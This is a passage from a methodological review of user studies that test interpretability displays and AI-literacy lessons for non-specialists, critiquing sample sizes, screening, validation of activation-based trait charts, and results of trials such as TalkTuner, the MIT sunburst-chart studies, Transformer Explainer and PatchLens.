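Karny and colleagues report the 0.36 improvement in the table for their charts. They had 246 participants in three display conditions, or 82 per condition if the groups were equal. In a simple comparison with one score per person, 82 people per group is enough to detect effects of about 0.44 or more. Taking several measurements from each person can reduce the number of participants needed.

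The last column shows the sample size needed for all five comparison conditions described above, not counting the group that sees the full display. Few researchers can run a study that large, so they have to decide which alternative explanation is most important to rule out. For a chart of chatbot traits, a good minimum is three groups, with one seeing the full chart, one seeing no display, and one seeing either the trait names alone or a simpler chart.

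Lengthening a test is often easier than recruiting more people. Suppose that people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of roughly 60%, and a display raises it by 6 points. On a test of 10 questions, luck adds so much variation that $d$ is only 0.33, and the study needs about 150 people per group. With 40 questions, $d$ rises to 0.47 and about 70 people per group are enough. Adjusting for a pre-test also reduces the number of people needed. If pre-test scores have a correlation of $r$ with final scores, the study needs only $1 - r^2$ times as many people, or about half as many when $r$ is 0.7. Having each person try both displays can reduce the number even more, which helps explain how Borowski and colleagues found a clear difference with ten participants.

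Researchers who want to draw conclusions about a whole model also need to test enough of its units, such as neurons. Before their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between models would take about 84 units from each model, with 30 answers per unit. At 40 answers per person, they needed 63 people per model.

Planning a study around an effect from a small earlier one is risky, because small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when they overestimate the effect. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original forced-choice experiment online in 2021, they recruited 130 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the first. Photographs outperformed the alternative by 84% to 65%, a difference so large that about 13 people per group would have been enough, though the researchers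 couldn't have known that beforehand.

### Who takes part and whose answers count

"Non-specialist" has no standard meaning. The novices in the ELIA study were computer science undergraduates, while Lincroft and colleagues mean people without a background in machine learning research. Borowski and colleagues counted people as experts if they were familiar with feature visualisation or with the type of image model under study. They found no significant difference between experts and laypeople, but with 23 participants in total, they could have missed all but a very large difference.

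Online recruitment makes it harder to tell specialists from ordinary users. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a study of image models, recruited "AI taskers" from the website Prolific, who have proven skills in evaluating and training AI. They are suitable participants for testing a developer tool, but they don't represent ordinary chatbot users well, and some may also be included in a general sample. Researchers should ask participants about machine learning training, programming and paid AI work as well as chatbot use, and decide before the study which answers make someone a specialist.

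Researchers also need to deal with careless answers. For the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers in six mainly English-speaking countries who had completed at least 2,000 tasks with a 99% approval rate. They then discarded anyone who rushed the instructions, took too long overall, failed the practice questions three times, chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time, or got more than one of five obvious questions wrong. Only 76,000 of the 133,310 trials passed every check. Some failed only because a technical fault let people take part twice, but about 35% of all trials failed for other reasons, even though the workers were experienced.

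Strict screening can bias the result. If people must pass practice questions that use the display, researchers will exclude those who can't read it, and the study will overstate how much the display helps the public. The comparison group has no display to misread, so it may lose fewer people, leaving two groups that are no longer alike. An attention check is fairer if it doesn't involve the display and comes before random assignment. Researchers can also report the results with everyone included.

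Obvious questions have also become less useful as attention checks, because participants can give them to a chatbot. In the odd-one-out task, Paulo and Belrose found that Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, ranked features by difficulty much as the human participants did (a correlation of 0.85).

Even attentive people make mistakes, and these matter most when what they are looking for is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among online workers judging whether pictures contained clear concepts such as lizards. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a lizard, a worker with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. When three workers all say the same picture shows a lizard, they will be right about 75% of the time, if their errors are independent.

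Researchers can find a favourable result by trying enough combinations of exclusion rules and group comparisons. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons. If those were independent and no display had any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be about 40%. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study, which means publishing the main comparison, the questions that count towards the score, the sample size and the exclusion rules before collecting data. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues fixed their exclusion rules in advance, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues fully preregistered their apartment-price experiments. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label what they find as exploratory and test it on new people.

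## Trials of displays that show a chatbot's internal traits to its users

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates of its user, with 19 people. Two later trials at MIT, with 80 and 246 people, used a sunburst chart of the chatbot's own traits. Only the largest trial compared people's beliefs about the chatbot with and without a display, and its result depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a correct belief.

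### What TalkTuner's users learned and what they reported

TalkTuner gets its estimates from probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. To train them, Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find a suitable set of real conversations, so they used language models to generate thousands. To estimate a trait, the software adds the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message, and a probe classifies the activation at the end of the added text. On generated conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time.

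The buttons that change an estimate use a different set of directions from the bar that displays it. The buttons' directions came from probes trained without the added sentence. These probes were slightly worse at reading the user's attributes (91–96%) but better at changing the chatbot's answers. For each attribute, the researchers generated answers to 30 questions under two opposite settings and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for. GPT-4 was right on 93–100% of questions with the buttons' directions and 80–93% with the bar's. That is a good reason to use both sets, but someone who pins "male" at 100% is setting a different quantity from the one the bar measured.

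In the user study, each person planned a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise routine, using a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard without buttons for another, and the full dashboard for the third. The researchers randomised the tasks but don't seem to have varied the order of the interfaces. The participants were far from typical chatbot users, since nine had doctorates and most came from science or technology.

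Only one finding was checked against an outside standard. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they matched 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, but the sample is too small to establish a gap between men and women in general. After one woman told the chatbot "I don't own any dresses", the dashboard showed her as a man with only some schooling.

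These percentages describe the dashboard and don't measure what people learned from it. They are also a poor measure of faithfulness, because an estimate that is wrong about the user can still correctly show how the model has classified them, which is the purpose of an interpretability interface. For example, one man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman.

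The remaining results are self-reported. Seven people said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and five found it uncomfortable to see its estimates about them. On a seven-point scale, participants' average rating was 6.11 for wanting to see the estimates in future and 6.00 for wanting the buttons. Participants also reported whether the chatbot's answers had changed as expected, but only after using the buttons, when it is easy to feel that one expected what happened. Asking people to write down the change they expected before they clicked would have made this a test of counterfactual simulation.

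Nearly half of the participants described biased answers, which is the best sign that people learned something. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting the gender to male.

 

These people had changed something inside the model and seen the result, and the 30-question tests confirm that such changes affect its answers. It is less certain that the chatbot treats real users the same way, because fixing an estimate at 100% may push the activations further than an ordinary conversation would.

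### Calculating a trait score

The sunburst chart in the MIT trials uses the trait directions described earlier. A made-up example with only two numbers per activation shows how a direction becomes a wedge on the chart:

1. Replies written under empathetic system prompts have an average activation of (1, −1). Replies written under unempathetic ones average (−3, −4).
2. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction $v = (4, 3)$.
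3. A user sends a message, and the activation at the last token before the reply is $a = (0, -2)$. The score is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2} = \frac{0 \times 4 + (-2) \times 3}{4^2 + 3^2} = -0.24$$

4. In simulated conversations designed to make the model as unempathetic as possible, the lowest score was −1.2. Dividing −0.24 by −1.2 gives 0.2, so the chart shows "unempathetic" at 20% and "empathetic" at zero.

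The 2025 version divides by the length of $v$ twice, which doesn't change the result. It takes its extremes only from system prompts because the conversation hasn't started yet.

Dividing by the squared length puts the two group averages one unit apart, but it doesn't put zero halfway between them. In the example, the empathetic average is 0.04 and the unempathetic average is −0.96. The user's message scored −0.24, much closer to the empathetic average, yet the chart labels the chatbot unempathetic. Neither MIT paper describes a correction for this, so a negative empathy score may not mean that the model is closer to its unempathetic state.

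Rescaling can also distort comparisons between the two poles, because the software scales each side separately. If the highest simulated score in the example were 0.3, a score of +0.24 would appear as 80% empathetic and a score of −0.24 as 20% unempathetic.

### What the validation covered

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had another language model write system prompts for different levels of each trait, then tested how well a straight line related the intended level to the score. In the 2025 version, with 25 prompts per trait, $R^2$ (the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for) was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination (making things up).

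The 2026 version did much better, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 for each of its six traits, using 100 prompts per trait. Karny and colleagues had switched from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after finding that smaller models, including the one from their earlier trial, behaved inconsistently in conversation. The directions for toxicity and sycophancy still did poorly at first, partly because Llama's refusals left too few examples of the bad behavior. The researchers fixed this by generating five times as many replies and using a stronger model to judge them.

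A high $R^2$ doesn't show where zero should be, since a straight line fits equally well wherever it crosses zero. It also shows only that the score follows the trait level specified in the system prompt. Three people rated a sample of the prompts, and their ratings were within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale, so the prompts did specify roughly the right amount of each trait. But this part of the validation didn't include ratings of the chatbot's replies, and a model can represent an instruction internally without fully following it.

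Other researchers have checked trait directions against behaviour. In *PERSONA* (2026), several language models rated replies from 0 to 100 while the researchers pushed activations along directions for personality traits. The ratings for inventiveness rose from about 40 to about 95, and the raters agreed closely. They also agreed on which traits were hard to increase, a difficulty the paper attributes to safety training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies a similar test to 53 traits and classifies how a model's behaviour responds as the push gets stronger. These tests can reveal a direction that predicts a trait on the chart but has little effect on the replies.

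Karny and colleagues tested whether scores respond to what users write. Messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 under an ordinary assistant prompt, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, which would have appeared as almost no change on a user's chart. Either the messages didn't make the model more sycophantic, or they did and the score didn't reflect the change.

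### The 2025 trial: designing a chatbot

In the first MIT trial, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. Participants predicted its traits, then chatted with it for ten minutes and could revise the prompt at any time. About half saw the sunburst chart before chatting, while the others saw a list of the traits with definitions.

In the best-known result, people misjudged 11 of 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. But everyone made these predictions before the chart appeared, so the result can't show whether the chart helps. The trial didn't test afterwards whether people could predict the chatbot's traits.

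The count of 11 also makes people's predictions sound worse than they were. Participants gave only eight ratings, each on a scale between two opposites. The researchers split each rating into two traits, then dropped "toxic" because no chatbot scored above zero on it, which left 15. Someone who expected too much honesty could therefore be marked wrong on both "honest" and "sycophantic". For all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. So participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait, and mainly misjudged the amount.

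Whether people were wrong about the amount of a trait depends on the scale, which is the least well-supported part of the score. Among the desirable traits, people most overestimated encouraging, honest and factual, which belong to the three directions with the weakest validation. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that converting coarse ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended.

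After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than people who had not (5.60 vs. 5.13 out of 7, d = 0.46, p = .042). This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the chart increased trust. The chart group had already reported more trust before seeing the chart, by about 0.29 standard deviations (estimated from the test statistic), and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The difference in final trust was also the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons.

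The chart had no detectable effect on participants' confidence in predicting unintended behaviour, how often they revised their prompts, or the traits of their final chatbots. With 80 people, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The chart also had few revisions to influence, since participants wrote an average of only 1.6 prompts each. Revising a prompt erased the conversation, and both groups were already happy with their chatbots. Participants still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

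Karny and colleagues report the same main results in the 2026 conference version. In the MIT Media Lab interview, Pataranutaporn says the trial shows that "transparency alone is not enough", since people trusted the system more but didn't design differently. If the chart did raise trust, that would be concerning, because the trial gives no evidence that people had learned anything to justify the extra trust.

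### The 2026 trial: following a conversation

The second trial, first reported under the title *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (2026), measured what people believed after seeing the chart. The 246 participants each had two sessions, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bold character willing to role-play. In each session, they read the system prompt and rated, on scales from −10 to +10, where they expected the chatbot to fall on the six traits. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the traits again.

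No participants saw a chart in the first session. For the second, Karny and colleagues randomly assigned 81 people to see a list of trait names and definitions, 85 to see a static chart based on the system prompt, and 80 to see a chart that updated after every message. This design is much stronger than the 2025 trial's because practice affected all three groups, and the comparison group, which saw the list, got the same reminder of what to look for as the chart groups.

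The researchers divided the ratings by 10 to match the scores, then calculated each person's error across the six traits:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}$$

A lower error is better, and someone who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. For the main result, the researchers compared ratings with each trait's average score over the whole conversation. They also compared ratings with the scores at the start and at the end.

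People who saw either chart had smaller errors than those who saw the list (d = −0.36, p = .008), and people who saw the updating chart had smaller errors than those who saw the static one (d = −0.32, p = .037). If errors varied about as much in the second session as they seem to have in the first, a d of −0.36 corresponds to a fall of roughly 0.06 in an error of about 0.65. On the scale participants used, that is a little over half a point out of a typical error of more than six.

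Together, the two effect sizes suggest that the updating chart was about 0.5 standard deviations better than the list. The static chart was only about 0.2 better, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. The charts mainly helped people using the role-playing chatbot, which was harder to judge.

The evidence for the updating chart's advantage is also weaker than the evidence for charts in general. The advantage appeared only when the researchers used the average score, not the starting or final one. They argue that the average best matches the question, which asked people to rate the chatbot after observing the conversation. That is reasonable, but they did not preregister the study, so readers can't confirm that they chose this measure before seeing the data. The updating version also added the panel plotting one trait over time and the alerts about sudden changes,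 so it is unclear which addition helped.

### When the display is also the answer key

Karny and colleagues marked people's ratings against the same scores that the charts displayed. This overlap is clearest in the ratings people made before chatting. In the second session, the chart groups filled in the rating form with the starting scores, which were the correct answers, beside it on the screen. The charts had their largest effect on this measure (d = −0.49), which the researchers describe as mainly a comprehension check.

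They argue that the main result is different because participants had to judge the whole conversation, which meant combining what they had seen into a mental model of the chatbot rather than copying a number from one turn. They also point out that all groups spent the same amount of time on the task.

The argument rules out only the simplest kind of copying. Someone who estimates the day's average temperature by watching a thermometer has still learned it from the thermometer, and if the readings are wrong, the estimate will be too. Because the answer key was taken from the display, a chart of random numbers could have produced the same result. The result shows that people can read the chart and remember roughly what it showed over ten minutes. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that they understood the chatbot better.

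The first session's results are a reason to doubt that the scores match what people mean by these traits. After people chatted for ten minutes, their ratings were further from the starting scores than before. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Comparing the ratings with the average or final scores instead didn't reverse the pattern. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing a chatbot's replies doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. Another explanation is that people did learn how the chatbot behaved, but the scores measure something else.

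Three participants whose conversations the paper describes show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart:

| Chart | Topics | Average empathy score | Participant's final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Personal finance, after a change of topic | −0.51 | −0.7 |
| Updating | Politics, then retirement savings | −0.46 | −0.4 |
| Updating | Making friends and narrating audiobooks | −0.38 | +1.0 |

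The person in the first row found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" from its replies alone, and the hidden score matched that judgment. They couldn't have copied their answer from the static chart, which still showed slight empathy. This is some evidence that the score can reflect how a chatbot comes across.

The person in the last row had the updating chart but chose to judge the chatbot by its words. They called it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating, although its empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues treat this as a large error, though they accept that the replies read as supportive on the surface. But if empathy means how the chatbot treats the user, this participant may have been right and the chart wrong.

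A supportive chatbot could get a negative empathy score simply because the scale's zero point is in the wrong place. The score could also depend on the subject of the conversation. The example prompts for the empathy direction contrast reflecting someone's emotions with "focusing only on facts", so practical advice about savings or audiobooks might score as unempathetic however kindly the chatbot gives it. All three conversations in the table involved practical questions, but three cases picked to illustrate good and bad ratings can't establish that the subject affects the score. It would be easy to test this by comparing the scores of warm and cold replies to the same practical question.

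Karny and colleagues have a serious reason for not relying on text alone, because a model might lean towards agreeing with a user without its wording revealing this, and a display of its activations could show what readers would miss. But that would count against the audiobook participant only if the low score predicted something, such as colder replies later on. The researchers also built the trait directions from replies that a language model had judged by their text, so it is fair to ask whether the scores match the text in real conversations.

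An independent answer key could come from people who rate the conversations without seeing any scores. The researchers could then compare participants' ratings with those judgements as well as with the chart:

| Chart users, compared with the list group, are | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Closer to both the scores and the independent ratings | The chart taught them about the chatbot's behaviour |
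| Closer to the scores only | They learned to read the chart |
| Closer to the scores but further from the independent ratings | The chart misled them about the behaviour they had seen |

Karny and colleagues have released their data, so if it includes the conversations, other researchers could do this without running another trial. A better test for future studies would be forward simulation with the chart hidden, so that people couldn't read the answers from it. This would show whether they had learned something they could use without the chart.

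### Whether the charts reduced overconfidence

Participants rated how well they could predict a chatbot's behaviour before and after the 2026 trial. The average rating rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = .046) in the group that saw only the list, but did not rise significantly in the chart groups. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts tempered overconfidence, and Pataranutaporn says in the MIT Media Lab interview that people who see the changing scores are less likely to become overconfident.

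The paper reports no test that directly compares the two groups' changes in confidence. Without one, a significant rise in the list group and no significant rise in the chart group don't show that the groups differ. If the 165 chart users' confidence had risen by 0.2 points, with a similar spread of answers, that rise would not have been significant (p of about 0.15), but neither would the difference between it and the list group's rise of 0.41 (p of about 0.4). The list group's rise was also only just significant, and the 2025 trial found no significant difference between groups in how confidence changed.

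Even if the difference were confirmed, it wouldn't show whether anyone was overconfident. The people in the list group had just spent 20 minutes with two chatbots, and the trial didn't test whether this made them better at predicting replies. If it did, their extra confidence might have been justified.

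## Trials of tools that teach non-specialists how a language model works

The charts in the MIT trials describe one chatbot at a time. Other tools teach people how language models work in general, for example that a model writes one token at a time and keeps no record of why it chose each one. Researchers can use ordinary knowledge questions to test what people learned, but interpreting a difference in scores, or the lack of one, is harder.

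### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in a web browser and shows text flowing from left to right through the parts of the model, ending in a list of possible next tokens with their probabilities. Users can type their own text and open each part to see the arithmetic. They can also move a slider for temperature, often called a "creativity" control, and see that it only makes the probabilities more or less even. More than 563,000 people have used the tool, according to Georgia Tech, where most of its developers work.

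*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool, and the paper's 2026 version reports a randomised trial. The participants, recruited online, said they wanted to learn how generative AI works but knew little about it. They spent up to 45 minutes with either the tool, a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or a widely watched video series, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut irrelevant material from the blog post and the videos, and the quiz covered only concepts that all three resources taught.

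People who had used the tool got 73.3% of the questions right, or about five out of seven. They did significantly better than each of the other two groups (p = .021 for both comparisons). The researchers used one-sided tests, meaning they checked for a difference only in the direction they expected. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to about .04, which is still significant but less convincing.

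The exclusions are another reason for caution. Of 128 people who started, the researchers dropped 38, some for rushing and others for failing simple questions about the material studied, such as the range of the temperature slider. This left 30 people in each of the three groups. The questions differed between groups, so the screening may have been stricter for one group than another. No group took the quiz without a lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much people learned from any of the three resources.

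Cho and colleagues think the tool's interactive features explain its advantage. Its users did better than the blog post's readers on how a model turns scores into a choice of token (p = .011), which the tool teaches with sliders, and comparatively badly on the one topic without an interactive element. Their explanation is plausible, but almost every topic had only one question, and nobody tested a version of the tool without the interactive features.

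The video group scored lower than the tool group but rated their understanding about as highly. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted once the quiz began that they didn't remember the details. Cho and colleagues suspect an illusion of understanding like the one Rozenblit and Keil described, since people can easily follow a well-told story and still forget it.

### Why scores fell after lessons on language models

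*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, reports a larger experiment that seems to show that lessons on language models can do harm. It randomly assigned 605 people to an interactive web page, a PDF of the same material or no tutorial. Each person studied one of four topics, so each combination of topic and format had about 50 people. Average scores rose between the first test and the second on three topics, but scores on language models fell in every group. That fall was significant in the two groups that had a tutorial (p = .01 for each) but not in the group that had none (p = .11).

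Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to understand than a topic such as fairness because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. A simpler explanation is that the second test was harder. Before the interactive lesson, participants answered questions about a model that summarised scientific papers. Afterwards, they answered questions about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a legal brief. The researchers didn't swap the two scenarios for half the participants, so any difference in difficulty would look like learning or forgetting.

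The fairness results suggest that the two sets of questions differed greatly in difficulty. People who had no tutorial on fairness still improved from 0.39 to 0.75 out of 1. They had studied nothing in between, so the second set was almost certainly much easier. Differences in difficulty large enough to cause that rise could also have caused the much-discussed fall.

The lesson also had little to do with the test. On the interactive page, people hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model suggests for the gap, and then see how the suggestions change when they edit the rest of the sentence. Someone could learn a lot about prediction from this and still not know what can go wrong when a lawyer relies on a chatbot.

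Comparing the groups avoids most of these problems, because the questions changed in the same way for everyone. Across all four topics, after adjusting for first-test scores, the interactive group scored about one point out of 100 higher than the PDF group and four points higher than the group with no tutorial. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that interactive lessons help and even weaker evidence that they hurt.

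People's ratings of their own AI knowledge went up while their scores on language models went down, so they evidently didn't notice the decline. The average rating rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale after the interactive lesson and by 0.15 after the PDF, both significant increases, compared with 0.08 for people who had no lesson.

### Reading an activation and replacing it

Those two lessons either leave out the model's activations or show them only as part of the architecture. PatchLens, the browser tool described earlier, lets beginners use two techniques that researchers use to study how a model arrived at a particular answer.

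The logit lens turns an activation into words. At its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a large table of learned numbers, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step early. In simplified form,

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,h_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for the token in position $i$. If $\ell$ is the last layer, these are the scores the model really uses. At an earlier layer, they show roughly what it would predict if it had to stop there.

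When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the activation for "Tower" at layer 20 gives "France" the highest score and "Paris" the third highest. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this activation can't depend on the words "is in the city of". The model has linked the tower to France and Paris before the word "city" appears.

The lens displays information but can't show that the model uses it. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 20, and the model may rely on something that never appears among the top tokens. To find out whether an activation matters, someone has to change it and check whether the model's output changes.

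Activation patching does this with three runs of the model:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation for "Tower" at layer 20.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the activation for "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the saved one. Let the model finish as usual. It answers "Paris".

When a PatchLens learner moves the activation, the later layers seem to combine the new information about the landmark with the rest of the second prompt, which still requires a city as the answer. Someone who relied only on the lens might expect the answer to become "France" instead, because "France" is at the top of the activation's list.

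The patch shows only that the replaced activation was enough to change this answer, so researchers repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. A patch that changes nothing is even harder for a beginner to interpret. The relevant information may be somewhere else, the two prompts may be badly matched, or the software may have failed, and the screen looks much the same in each case.

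### What happened when philosophy students tried the logit lens

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens in a programming notebook, first on set examples and then on a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student looking for gender stereotypes gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in the middle layers several times. The final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

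The observation is sound, and the student was rightly unsure what it proved about the model in general. Others had trouble reading the display. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual format for logit lens results, and several were puzzled that the model made a prediction after every word of the prompt, not just at the end.

Most students said the workshop had expanded their understanding. Some became more confident in explaining how a model produces text, while those who had started out most confident became less so. One of the latter, who had studied computer science, wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop in confidence as recalibration, because the same students were making competent observations.

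The students' new ratings may be more accurate, but the workshop didn't test what they knew, so there is no way to tell. People who start near the top of a scale also tend to give lower ratings the second time, whatever happens in between. Several students said they trusted the logit lens because they trusted the people running the workshop, which is a poor basis for trusting or distrusting a tool.

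### The PatchLens trial

For the main trial, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online with no formal background in AI and at least a moderate interest in how it generates language. They randomly assigned 32 of the 61 people in the final analysis to a guided PatchLens lesson and 29 to Transformer Explainer. Most participants already used generative AI several times a week. The typical session took just under an hour and ended with the 13 multiple-choice questions introduced earlier.

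One question describes a model that writes, "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin," and asks what the 99% means. The model generated that figure the same way as the rest of the sentence, so it is a poor indicator of whether the claim is true. Another question asks why a chatbot might cite a court case that doesn't exist. The right answer is that the chatbot was predicting likely text, as it does when its statements are correct.

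PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. Guessing would give 3.25. The difference of −1.22 questions (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34) isn't statistically significant, but the trial doesn't show that both tools taught people equally well.

### How to read an inconclusive result

A confidence interval shows which true differences are reasonably compatible with the data. Here a negative number means that Transformer Explainer users know more:

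| If the true difference were | Does the 95% interval exclude it? |
|---|---|
| PatchLens ahead by 1 question | Yes |
| No difference | No |
| Transformer Explainer ahead by 1 question | No |
| Transformer Explainer ahead by 2.2 questions | No |
| Transformer Explainer ahead by 3 questions | Yes |

The trial gives fairly good evidence that PatchLens is not better than Transformer Explainer by more than about a third of a question. The two tools could be equal, or Transformer Explainer could be better by as much as two and a half questions, a large gap on a 13-question test. To show that the tools are roughly equal, the researchers would have had to define a negligible difference beforehand, say one question, and then obtain an interval entirely between −1 and 1.

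Lincroft and colleagues report that the smallest true difference their trial could reliably detect, with 80% power, was 2.20 questions. Smaller differences could still be real, and an observed difference of about 1.6 would have been statistically significant. If the true difference were the 1.22 they observed, a trial like this would detect it only about a third of the time.

The test's reliability, .756 on a scale from 0 to 1, indicates how consistently the questions separate people who know more from people who know less. It determines the standard error of measurement, which is the typical amount of luck in one person's score:

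$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD}\times\sqrt{1-\text{reliability}} \approx 3.1 \times \sqrt{1-0.756} \approx 1.53$$

SD here is the standard deviation of scores across people, about 3.1 questions. Someone who scored 8 could easily have scored 7 or 9 on a different set of similar questions.

Lincroft and colleagues point out that the difference between the groups is smaller than this error (0.80 times its size). That comparison makes the result look weaker than it is, because the error of 1.53 applies to one person, and random errors mostly cancel out when researchers average the results of about 30 people. The confidence interval already accounts for the random error that remains.

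Even a perfectly reliable test would have given an interval of roughly −2.6 to 0.1, which still includes zero. The trial's main limitation was its small sample. By the sample-size formula given earlier, it would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.22.

The estimate also depends on small decisions about the analysis. The question about labelled film reviews, whose correct answer uses a term that only Transformer Explainer teaches ("weights"), accounts for a quarter of the difference. Without it, Transformer Explainer users lead by 0.91 out of 12, with an interval from 2.36 ahead to 0.54 behind. If the question is kept but six people whom the researchers excluded are put back, the lead falls by more than half, to 0.54 out of 13. A result that changes this much is too fragile to base a policy on, although excluding the six was reasonable, since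 four of them had resubmitted the screening survey, changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified.

At the start, Transformer Explainer users were more interested in learning about AI, while PatchLens users had seen more about it in the media. Adjusting for this barely changed the difference between the tools (−1.28). Transformer Explainer came out ahead in every version of the analysis, but every interval includes zero. The versions also reuse nearly all the same people and questions, so their agreement adds little evidence.

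### Confidence, prompts and effort

After the test, participants rated how well they could explain each of nine topics. PatchLens users rated themselves 3.45 out of 5 on average and scored 57% on the test, while Transformer Explainer users rated themselves 3.30 and scored 67%. Both differences could easily be due to chance (the interval for the difference in ratings runs from −0.33 to 0.65), so they don't show that PatchLens made people overconfident. Lincroft and colleagues say that the groups differed more in how accurately they judged their understanding than in their scores, but they give no interval for that difference, and a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular score.

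In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. It is less clear whether people could tell which topics they had understood, partly because 15 of the 61 participants gave all nine topics the same rating.

The clearest difference between the groups was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many adapted questions from the lesson. One example from the lesson, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", shows that the model has no record of anything said outside the prompt, and a participant tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet. Another got the model to continue a false pattern about cats being made of small mice.

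Almost all the prompts that Transformer Explainer users ran just added words to the sentence already on the screen, even though many people in the earlier trial had singled out typing their own text as helpful. The most likely reason is that Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running, whereas PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and each unit of its lesson suggests one for the learner to write. The result shows that a guided lesson can get beginners to experiment, but not that the experiments taught them anything, since the group that wrote more prompts didn't score higher.

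PatchLens users also found their session less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer users (p = .009). This was the only clear difference among four measures of user experience, and it would survive a correction for testing all four. Written comments suggest that jargon and missing background knowledge made Transformer Explainer more demanding. About 45% of its users mentioned one of these problems, compared with 9% of PatchLens users, who more often had trouble operating the interface. PatchLens avoids most technical terms, so its lesson may have been easier because it explained things better or because it covered less. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark on a standard usability scale.

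### Whether the lessons change how people use chatbots

A person could answer all 13 questions correctly and still believe whatever a chatbot says. None of the trials above examined how participants used a chatbot afterwards. Two school studies did test how students used one after a lesson on how it works, and their results seem to conflict.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a short introduction to ChatGPT, and the other was a longer text that explained how ChatGPT predicts tokens, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. Students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

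Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, but they also rejected more of the correct ones (36.8% compared with 19.1%, p = .025). They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works but made worse use of its help overall.

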